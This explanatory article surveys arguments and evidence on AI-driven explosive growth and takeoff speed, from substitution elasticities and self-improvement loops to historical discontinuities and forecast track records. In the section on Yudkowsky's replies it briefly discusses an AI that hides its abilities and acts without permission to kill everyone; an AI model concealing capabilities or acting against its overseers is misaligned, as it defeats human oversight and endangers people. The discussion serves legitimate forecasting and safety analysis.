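The bottleneck argument matters more for economic growth than for self-improvement alone, because an economy needs many kinds of work. Benjamin Jones gives the example of farming. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. But as farmers produced more with less work, food became cheaper, and agriculture shrank from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Further improvements in farming now add little to total output. Growth increasingly depends on things people want but haven't learned to produce much more efficiently, such as getting across town or mending a broken leg.

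Economists describe how easily one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines suddenly provide an unlimited amount of some tasks, which account for a share q of today's income. Total output then grows by a factor of

(1/(1−q))^(σ/(1−σ))

and no further.

| Share of tasks that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.37 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 |
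|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 3.8 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 15 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so Charles Jones estimated in slides for a talk at Stanford (2026) that an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2% richer. For an infinite supply of half of all tasks, Benjamin Jones calculated a gain of 50%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.37, while Davidson used a σ of 2/3 and got a fourfold increase. Spread over five years, a fourfold increase would be growth of 32% a year, which is explosive while it lasts, but a 50% increase would be only about 8% a year.

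The table also shows how much the last tasks matter. If σ is 1/2, going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated raises output tenfold, while automating the first half only doubles it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the remaining tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. He concludes that economic growth won't accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of tasks.

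Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how long this might take. In their model, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Using American data, they estimate that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, even if existing machines had kept improving. When they assume that AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth accelerates for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Output becomes infinite in about 2060 if they instead assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

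Both results depend on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call heroic, and they warn that their numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even the fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, underestimates the pace of automation, and predicts growth of at least 30% by then. They disagree largely about how soon machines will take over the last tasks, and past growth rates provide little evidence about that.

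Research also has bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones argues that an AI scientist would still have to wait for experimental results, and would wait years if it needed a larger particle accelerator to test a theory. AI could perhaps choose better experiments or run more of them in simulation, but it can't replace every observation with reasoning.

### Growth faster than exponential, without a singularity

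If the loop became strong enough for growth to accelerate, the research equation would imply infinite technology at a finite date. But each round of improvement takes time, and Ord shows that a singularity requires the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The size of each improvement matters much less, as long as the improvements add up without limit.

The table compares three ways an AI system's ability might grow from a starting level of 1. In the first, each round doubles the system's ability and takes half as long as the one before.

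| Months since the start | Rounds of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, each doubling ability | Rounds of 3 months, each doubling ability | Rounds of 3 months that multiply ability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 18 | 4 | 64 | 2.1 million |
| 21 | 8 | 128 | 268 million |
| 24 | infinite | 256 | 69 billion |

The shrinking rounds add up to exactly 24 months, so infinitely many of them fit into two years. For almost all of that time they produce less progress than regular three-month rounds that also double ability, and they pull ahead only about three days before the end. In the last column, growth is far faster than exponential. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then to 1, and approaches zero, yet ability remains finite at every date. So even a long run of shorter and shorter doublings is not a sign of a coming singularity.

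The rounds also have to shrink fast enough. If each round took 12 months divided by its number (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the lengths would also approach zero. But the first 100 rounds would take about five years and the first 1,000 about seven and a half, and the total would grow without limit, so there would be no singularity.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described doubling times that shrink fast enough for growth to become infinite in a finite time. If AIs doing research could double the speed of computers in two years, they would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. In reality, building factories and making chips also takes time, however quickly the designers think.

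Ord therefore expects the time per round to have a minimum. A new way of manufacturing chips can take decades to develop, and a better method for the initial training of AI models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that manages its work in seconds, but this would probably soon stop helping without changes to the model itself. Growth could accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate once they reach their minimum, and then level off as the technology approaches its limits. This path resembles a change from one of Hanson's growth modes to the next. It would also be dangerous, because a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of AI progress into a year.

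### How strong the loop is today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure whether AI's help with AI research is already enough to keep progress accelerating. The paper multiplies the strengths of three effects: how much more research a more capable AI can do, how much that research improves algorithms, and how much those better algorithms improve the next AI. If the product is greater than 1, progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no people or computing power.

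Using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability, they calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. A loop of that strength would still multiply each improvement by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, because each improvement would lead to another 60% as large, then to one 60% as large as that, and so on. But progress would continue only as long as companies kept adding people and computers.

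In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the researchers called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid, extended acceleration. The 9% figure is uncertain, and there is evidence that it has been rising. Published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve also vary widely, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and no company has said how much of its research budget pays for running AI researchers.

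The calculation also leaves out a second, slower feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers. This loop could help growth accelerate even if better algorithms alone were not enough.

Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues think "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the work than others. If training a model takes two processes that each use 50 hours of computing time, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. Further improvements to that process can't bring the total below 50 hours. Progress could also remain confined to tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the results, and do much less for the wider economy. Ord argues that progress over a limited period can be evidence for or against an explosion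 but cannot settle the question, because later returns might be higher or lower.

Researchers have directly measured how much AI contributes in some cases. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% of improvement took people about 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version with up to $10,000 to spend, enough to pay people for about 4% of improvement. The models made only small contributions.

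Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may save a lot of work at first, but people still have to pick the higher apples. Counting the improvements an agent finds can therefore exaggerate its effect on the pace of research, especially if people would soon have found the same ones.

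Figures on how much AI researchers use their own tools have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to using agents that write whole files. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. That would pay for four hours of human work at METR's rate, but the chart doesn't show how much faster the research went.

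Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI. METR's assessment the following month put recent progress at 1.9 times its earlier speed, with a range of uncertainty that extends above two. But a single doubling would not be enough to keep growth accelerating. If AI doubled the pace of research once, an ability that used to double every eight months would double every four and stay at that rate. For the next doublings to take two months and then one, AI's contribution would have to keep growing faster than new ideas become harder to find.

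## Whether smooth trends rule out a sudden jump

If AI restores the loop between output and ideas, growth might speed up over decades or over a few weeks. Under conclusion (b), the change will follow the trend rather than jump suddenly, so people would see it coming. Two arguments for this conclusion are easy to confuse. Hanson argues that no single project will leave the rest of the world behind, while Christiano argues that the world as a whole will pass through the intermediate stages.

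### Why one project should not outrun the world

In 2008 Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligent machines. According to Scott Alexander's later account, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the farming and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies and each invention made others possible. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own work would make it vastly more intelligent than people within a few hours to a few years.

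Hanson notes in his paper on growth modes that some part of the economy is often growing much faster than the rest, but nearly always slows down once the size of the whole economy limits it. An industry that makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows 50% a year faster than everything else would be as large as everything else after 17 years, so it has to slow down or transform the economy. Many inventions have set off booms of this kind, but by Hanson's count, only farming and industry have raised the whole economy's growth rate to their own in the last ten thousand years. A fast-growing AI industry is therefore weak evidence that world growth is about to change.

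He also argues that progress consists mostly of small improvements by many people. A company that makes one improvement still depends on thousands that it buys or copies from others, and its competitors can copy the one it made. A lab that finds a better way to train AI models needs chips and electricity from suppliers who also serve its rivals, so its lead should stay modest.

The size of a leader's advantage depends on how fast everyone is growing. If the economy doubles every 15 years, a leader with a three-month head start is about 1% larger than a follower. If it doubles every two weeks, as in Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode, three months is six and a half doublings, and the leader is about 90 times as large. For the lead to stay small, ideas and goods would have to spread much faster too. Hanson's forecast of very fast growth therefore makes his argument against a runaway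 leader harder to sustain.

### Why AI should be useful before it is overwhelming

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed section by section online, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. He expected AI that could raise growth to about 50% a year to come before AI that could raise it to 100%, and thought the gap would probably be years rather than months or decades. His test is based on this reasoning, and asks whether world output will double within some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

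Christiano's argument relies on investors. If they would pay some amount to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could only transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors looking for such opportunities will pay for each intermediate step as soon as it becomes possible, which leaves no huge gain for one project to make all at once. The argument holds only if people are already trying hard to improve the technology and can sell the partly improved version.

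On this view a "slow" takeoff brings large effects sooner, because the most powerful AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has already changed. Alexander reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The test has a mixed record on past world output. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks whether output ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The 6,000-year doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BCE was probably another exception, with no earlier doubling within 24,000 years. These figures are rough guesses, but both exceptions fall in the period when people were taking up farming, while the industrial revolution passes the test. That makes two exceptions in about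 sixteen doublings since 10,000 BCE, or one in two if we count economic revolutions instead.

### What AI Impacts found in past technologies

AI Impacts tried to measure how common jumps are. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change from friends, questions posted online and people responding to a reward offer. They then looked for measures with usable records and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

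They measured each jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. A century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up therefore does not count as a jump. A researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called it "robust" if it did.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, including 39 of more than a century's. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those exceeded a century. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, because one event can set records on several measures.

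| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude of a man-made object | about 230 |
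| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

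*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looks for what these events had in common. Several involved a threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record at the time had crossed at 288 knots. Rockets could improve steadily for years without affecting the record, but the first one to cross had to beat it by a huge margin. Similarly, aeroplanes needed a range of about 1,600 miles before their speed counted towards the record, and a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump. It could not have been predicted from the record for crossing the Atlantic alone.

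Jumps were also more common in measures that people were not mainly trying to improve. The 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's overall performance, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day, had only two jumps in total, neither longer than a century. This is the study's best support for Christiano's argument, since people work hardest on what they most want, but the sample is small.

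The same invention can be a jump on one measure and not on another. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight, but it is unclear whether they made explosive power any cheaper. In 1945, their cost mattered less than the ability of a single plane to carry enough explosive power to destroy a city.

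Some jumps marked the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress instead of a return to the old trend.

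### How rare jumps are

A typical trend in the study had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, so any particular measure has about a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade. However, these jumps made up about 14% of all progress, which is the more relevant figure for predicting how AI will get from its present level to a much higher one. Someone who watches a hundred unrelated measures should also expect about one jump per decade among them.

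These figures are probably too high, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts describes them as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. Some choices lowered the figures, since the study covered only part of the history of some trends and did not count a jump as robust if the earlier record was unclear. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

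Applying the results to AI is difficult because the study measures jumps in years of earlier progress. AI time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a ten-year jump would be 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. To make such a jump, a model would have to go from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take about 120,000 years. A one-year jump, from one hour to eight, would be startling but too small to count in the study.

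The study included two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and found no jump of ten years in either. The largest departure in chess was four years ahead of the trend. The image-recognition record covered only two years before AlexNet, the model the researchers were testing. These results make enormous jumps less likely, but they provide little evidence about jumps of a year or two.

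### Yudkowsky's replies

In 2021 Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend, growing by about 5% a year, until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Regulators have to approve new products, companies adopt them slowly, and laws restrict where people can build houses or work. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little if testing and approval still take months. But those obstacles would not stop an AI that acted without permission, and an AI planning to do so would have a reason to hide its abilities until it was confident of succeeding. Output could then look normal until the AI acted, without the four-year doubling that Christiano predicts.

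One answer is to track measures closer to the technology than world output. If weaker AI is useful, it should earn money even where regulation delays many of its uses. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, as Christiano's argument would predict. But Yudkowsky had allowed for this too, writing that someone might sell an excellent AI translator for six months before a catastrophe and that this would not prevent it. An ability that an AI hides would also not show up in revenue, so his objection about hidden abilities still stands.

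Yudkowsky also rejects Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come well before AI that is great at it. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which a tiny change in design is enough to raise the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to from 0.999 to 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size at 0.999 but grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001.

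Growth per round is small just above the threshold. At a growth factor of 1.001 per round, doubling takes 693 rounds. That is less than a second if each round lasts a thousandth of a second, but 58 years if each lasts a month. For AI, crossing the threshold would cause a sudden change only if the rounds were very short or the feedback kept getting stronger. Models of self-improving AI differ on both.

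Yudkowsky also objects that human brains, whose design has barely changed, produced all the trends in the historical record. Alexander quotes his example of minds that run a million times as fast as ours and so experience a year every 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed a year and a half to design the next generation of computers, since they would need only 47 seconds if thinking were the only thing that took time.

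This is a good reason not to assume that present doubling times will last, but it does not show that they will change suddenly. If AI takes over more of the research gradually, doubling times can shorten gradually too. The example supports a sudden jump only if AI moves very quickly from helping researchers to replacing them.

Yudkowsky often compares chimpanzees with people. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an argument that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is a slight hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold.

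Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could easily miss a simple change that would have made them much better at it. He argues that AI companies would be less likely to miss such a change because they are trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce very general abilities. Nobody knows whether AI developers will find such a change before less general AI has transformed the economy. The comparison shows that a jump is possible, but a single case gives little idea of how likely it is.

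### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Christiano prefers to compare AI with economic revolutions, computers, ships and chess programs, which mostly improved gradually. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. Astral Codex Ten calls such exchanges "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer one analogy with another.

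Yudkowsky complains that gradualists treat smooth progress as the default without showing why AI belongs with the smooth cases. He points out that no cryptocurrency had a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin appeared. But his examples are famous breakthroughs, which people remember partly because they were sudden. AI Impacts' study reduces this problem by counting cases systematically, although its sample also over-represents jumps.

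When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo a few days after the first exchange, Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated the size of its jump. He asked him whether he would expect neural networks to have caused a noticeable jump in chess programs. Programmers had worked on chess intensively for decades, so there were fewer easy gains left. Go had received less money and attention before DeepMind started working on it. Both games fit the idea that jumps are more likely when people suddenly put a large effort into a neglected field. Nuclear weapons fit it too, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

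Comparing AI with the features of past jumps is more useful than choosing a single analogy. AI is not neglected, and companies are competing to improve its overall usefulness, which suggests that its usefulness will grow fairly smoothly. But AI may have important thresholds. Automating the last essential tasks could raise output far more than automating earlier ones, and growth could change once feedback is strong enough to sustain itself instead of fading. Past technologies are therefore better evidence that AI's usefulness will improve gradually than that its effect on the world will be gradual.

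### How much warning a trend gives

The inference from trends also depends on which trend continues. If output follows a hyperbola with successive doubling times of 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, it is already growing by 6% a year when the eight-year doubling begins. The one-year doubling begins 14 years later, so people would have more than a decade to notice that something unusual was happening.

The new growth mode that Hanson forecasts could arrive with much less warning. Suppose the existing economy doubles every 15 years and a new sector doubles every two weeks. If the sector starts at a millionth of world output, or about $120 million a year, it equals the rest of the economy after 40 weeks. It adds its first percentage point to the annual growth rate only about five months before then.

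*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example that falls between these two cases. AI can do everything people do, so total output is the sum of AI output and human output. AI output triples every year. The table shows annual growth before total output first doubles within a year. In the last two columns, human output doubles every 15 years.

| Year | Hyperbola, B = 1 | AI sector that triples every year | New sector that doubles every two weeks |
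|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before | 17% | 6% | 5% |
| Four years before | 20% | 7% | 5% |
| Three years before | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| Two years before | 33% | 25% | 5% |
| One year before | 50% | 53% | 5% |
| Year of the first doubling | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two paths pass Christiano's test, but they would feel very different. In the second path (the middle column), growth rises from 7% to 100% in four years, which is less time than many governments need to plan and build a power station. The last path fails the test because output grows by only about a fifth in the four years before the year in which it doubles.

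Every path follows a simple mathematical trend. In the last two, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials, the total accelerates although neither sector does. Hanson's six-year transition is less abrupt than the last column because he lets the old and new economies blend. Smooth growth therefore does not guarantee much warning. To see a new growth mode coming, people would have to notice the new sector while it was still a tiny part of the economy.

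### One test that jumped in 2026

AI progress in 2026 is a small example of how a sudden change and a steady trend can occur together. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, reports that the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

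The September score comes from the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the games, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like comparison. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The gap between the two scores shows how much the surrounding software matters, not progress over time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, showed no comparable jump. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. The gain works out to about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 since late 2024.

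One reason for the difference is the percentage scale, which compresses changes near 0% and 100%. We can reduce this effect by converting each score into odds, dividing the percentage by what is left to reach 100%:

March: 0.5/99.5 ≈ 0.005

July: 30.2/69.8 ≈ 0.43

September: 62.7/37.3 ≈ 1.68

The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and another 3.9-fold in the six weeks to early September. They roughly tripled each month in both periods, even though the score gained percentage points faster after July. With only three scores, we can't be sure that this was a steady trend, but a sudden acceleration in the underlying ability isn't needed to explain them.

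The rise was still very fast compared with the index. At 14 points a year, the index would have gained about seven points over those six months, while the odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than 300-fold. Many of the games may require the same skills, such as exploring an unfamiliar environment and remembering what worked, so a model that learns them can improve on most of the games at once. Developers may also have worked on such problems after the test appeared. The scores alone don't show how much each of these contributed.

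An average of many tests can rise smoothly even if every test in it jumps. If twenty tests each take six months to go from 0% to 100%, and a new one starts to rise every three months, the average rises by about 20 percentage points a year. The way people choose tests also makes jumps more visible. Researchers design new tests that current models fail, then lose interest once models pass them, so many tests cover little more than the period when scores rise fastest.

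The ARC-AGI-3 rise would be a very small jump by AI Impacts' method. Neither the March score nor the July score has an earlier trend to compare it with, and the September score is only three or four months ahead of a straight line through those two. Yet in half a year, models went from failing almost completely to scoring most of the available points.

In March, a straight line through the index would have forecast its September value well. It could not have predicted the ARC-AGI-3 score, because nobody knew how much each point on the index would raise that score. The same problem applies to any important ability on which AI still scores close to zero.

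## Forecasts and surveys, and how they have scored

Most economists expect AI to change growth only modestly, even if AI becomes better than people at most kinds of work. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. They ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 and asked for forecasts of average annual US GDP growth over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

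Respondents first forecast growth overall, then on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and can do all this as cheaply and reliably as people. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI progress, 2025–2029 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–2049 |
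|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

An economy growing by 2.5% a year doubles every 28 years. At the highest figure in the table, 5.3%, it doubles every 13 years, compared with 2.6 years for explosive growth. The economists' forecasts are nonetheless higher than official and private ones, which are typically 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

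Respondents gave percentiles for growth, so their probability of explosive growth (30%) has to be inferred. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Within that scenario, the median economist put a 10% chance on growth above 7% in 2045–2049. Multiplying the two gives a 1.4% chance that the rapid scenario happens and growth exceeds 7%. The chance of 30% growth in that scenario must be smaller. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, but the published distributions are capped at 10%, so they don't show how far above.

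Economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues found that respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The rapid scenario comes close to full automation, from which Erdil and Besiroglu derive growth of 30% a year, but the median economist expects about a ninth of that. So better evidence about AI progress might not, by itself, bring the two sides much closer.

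The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and less often cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference, but these adjustments can't correct for people with strong views on AI being more willing to complete such a long survey.

Individual economists' estimates vary far more than these medians. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year once AI can do nearly all office work. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead, so his figure is not a forecast for 2050.

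### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus looked for early signs of acceleration in economic statistics. He uses "singularity" to mean a sharp and continuing rise in economic growth, not a date at which output becomes infinite. In his model, this happens if computers can easily replace workers and other inputs. Computing then makes up a growing share of production, and the whole economy begins to improve as fast as computers do. If computers can't easily replace other inputs, the economy remains limited by the tasks they do badly.

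Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what the statistics should look like as a singularity approaches, to provide tests for whether one is coming.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing down |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income, towards 100% | The share was rising slowly |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | Apart from computers, prices were falling slowly |
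| The stock of capital grows faster than output | It was growing more slowly |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly |
| Wages grow faster | Wage growth was slowing down |

According to Futurism, two of the seven indicators in the 2015 paper pointed to acceleration. These were the two rising shares, and at their recent pace both would have taken about a century to approach 100%. Nordhaus still concluded in the version published in 2021 that a singularity was not near, and put it no earlier than 2100. His data end before companies began spending heavily on generative AI.

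The tests are good evidence that growth was not about to accelerate when he wrote, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because a share can rise slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose information technology makes up 10% of the capital stock, and its ratio to all other capital doubles every ten years. In the first year its share rises by about 0.6 percentage points. At that pace it would take 64 years to reach half, but because the rise speeds up, it would take only 32. The tests would also give little warning of one of Hanson's new growth modes.

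### When forecasters expect advanced AI

Forecasts of AI capabilities are separate from forecasts of growth, since very capable AI might not lead to much faster growth. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

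Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Without that condition, their median year would be later.

The institute has also found that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but it doesn't establish how much earlier, because an expert can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate.

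Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median year for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047. Roodman's date for infinite world output is also 2047, but the matching dates do not confirm one another, because Roodman used no information about AI.

### How AI 2027 has scored

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, makes much more specific forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all the programming at a leading AI company early in 2027, then speeds up research enough to become superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario included numerical predictions for 2025, which the group later checked.

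AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual speed of progress with the speed predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A grade of 50% means a measure moved half as fast as predicted. The overall grade was about 65%. At that pace, events that the scenario placed 21 to 32 months after publication would take 32 to 49 months, which moves the final stage from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it put the final stage between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

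The scenario's accuracy varied widely by measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

METR's time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the chart the forecasters originally published, but that chart contained an error. Against a corrected version of the same model, it grew at 104% of the predicted pace. The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. Averaging over all the predictions would have given 75%.

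The most important measure for the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speedup produces the acceleration. This measure was also far behind, with a grade of 17% that a critic singled out in a discussion on Second Thoughts. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's creators, replied that the grade was so low mainly because the group now thought AI had helped less at the start than they had assumed. That explanation is fair, but it means the group had overestimated the effect from the beginning.

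In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and got 70 to 90%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's creators, used a figure of about 75%. Progress may have sped up, but the August grade is not directly comparable with the earlier one because it left out the old predictions about test scores in mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified.

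### Forecasts that rest on a doubling time

The same update explains a simple way to forecast when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. It starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and subtracts one, so that no help at all counts as zero. It then assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1)/(present speed-up − 1))

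Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the speed-up would reach 20 in about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. With the five-month doubling time but a present speed-up of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest possible value, the date would be 2030.

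Small revisions can therefore move these forecasts a long way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median date forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he had cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Another was that he had lowered the horizon he thought an AI programmer would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

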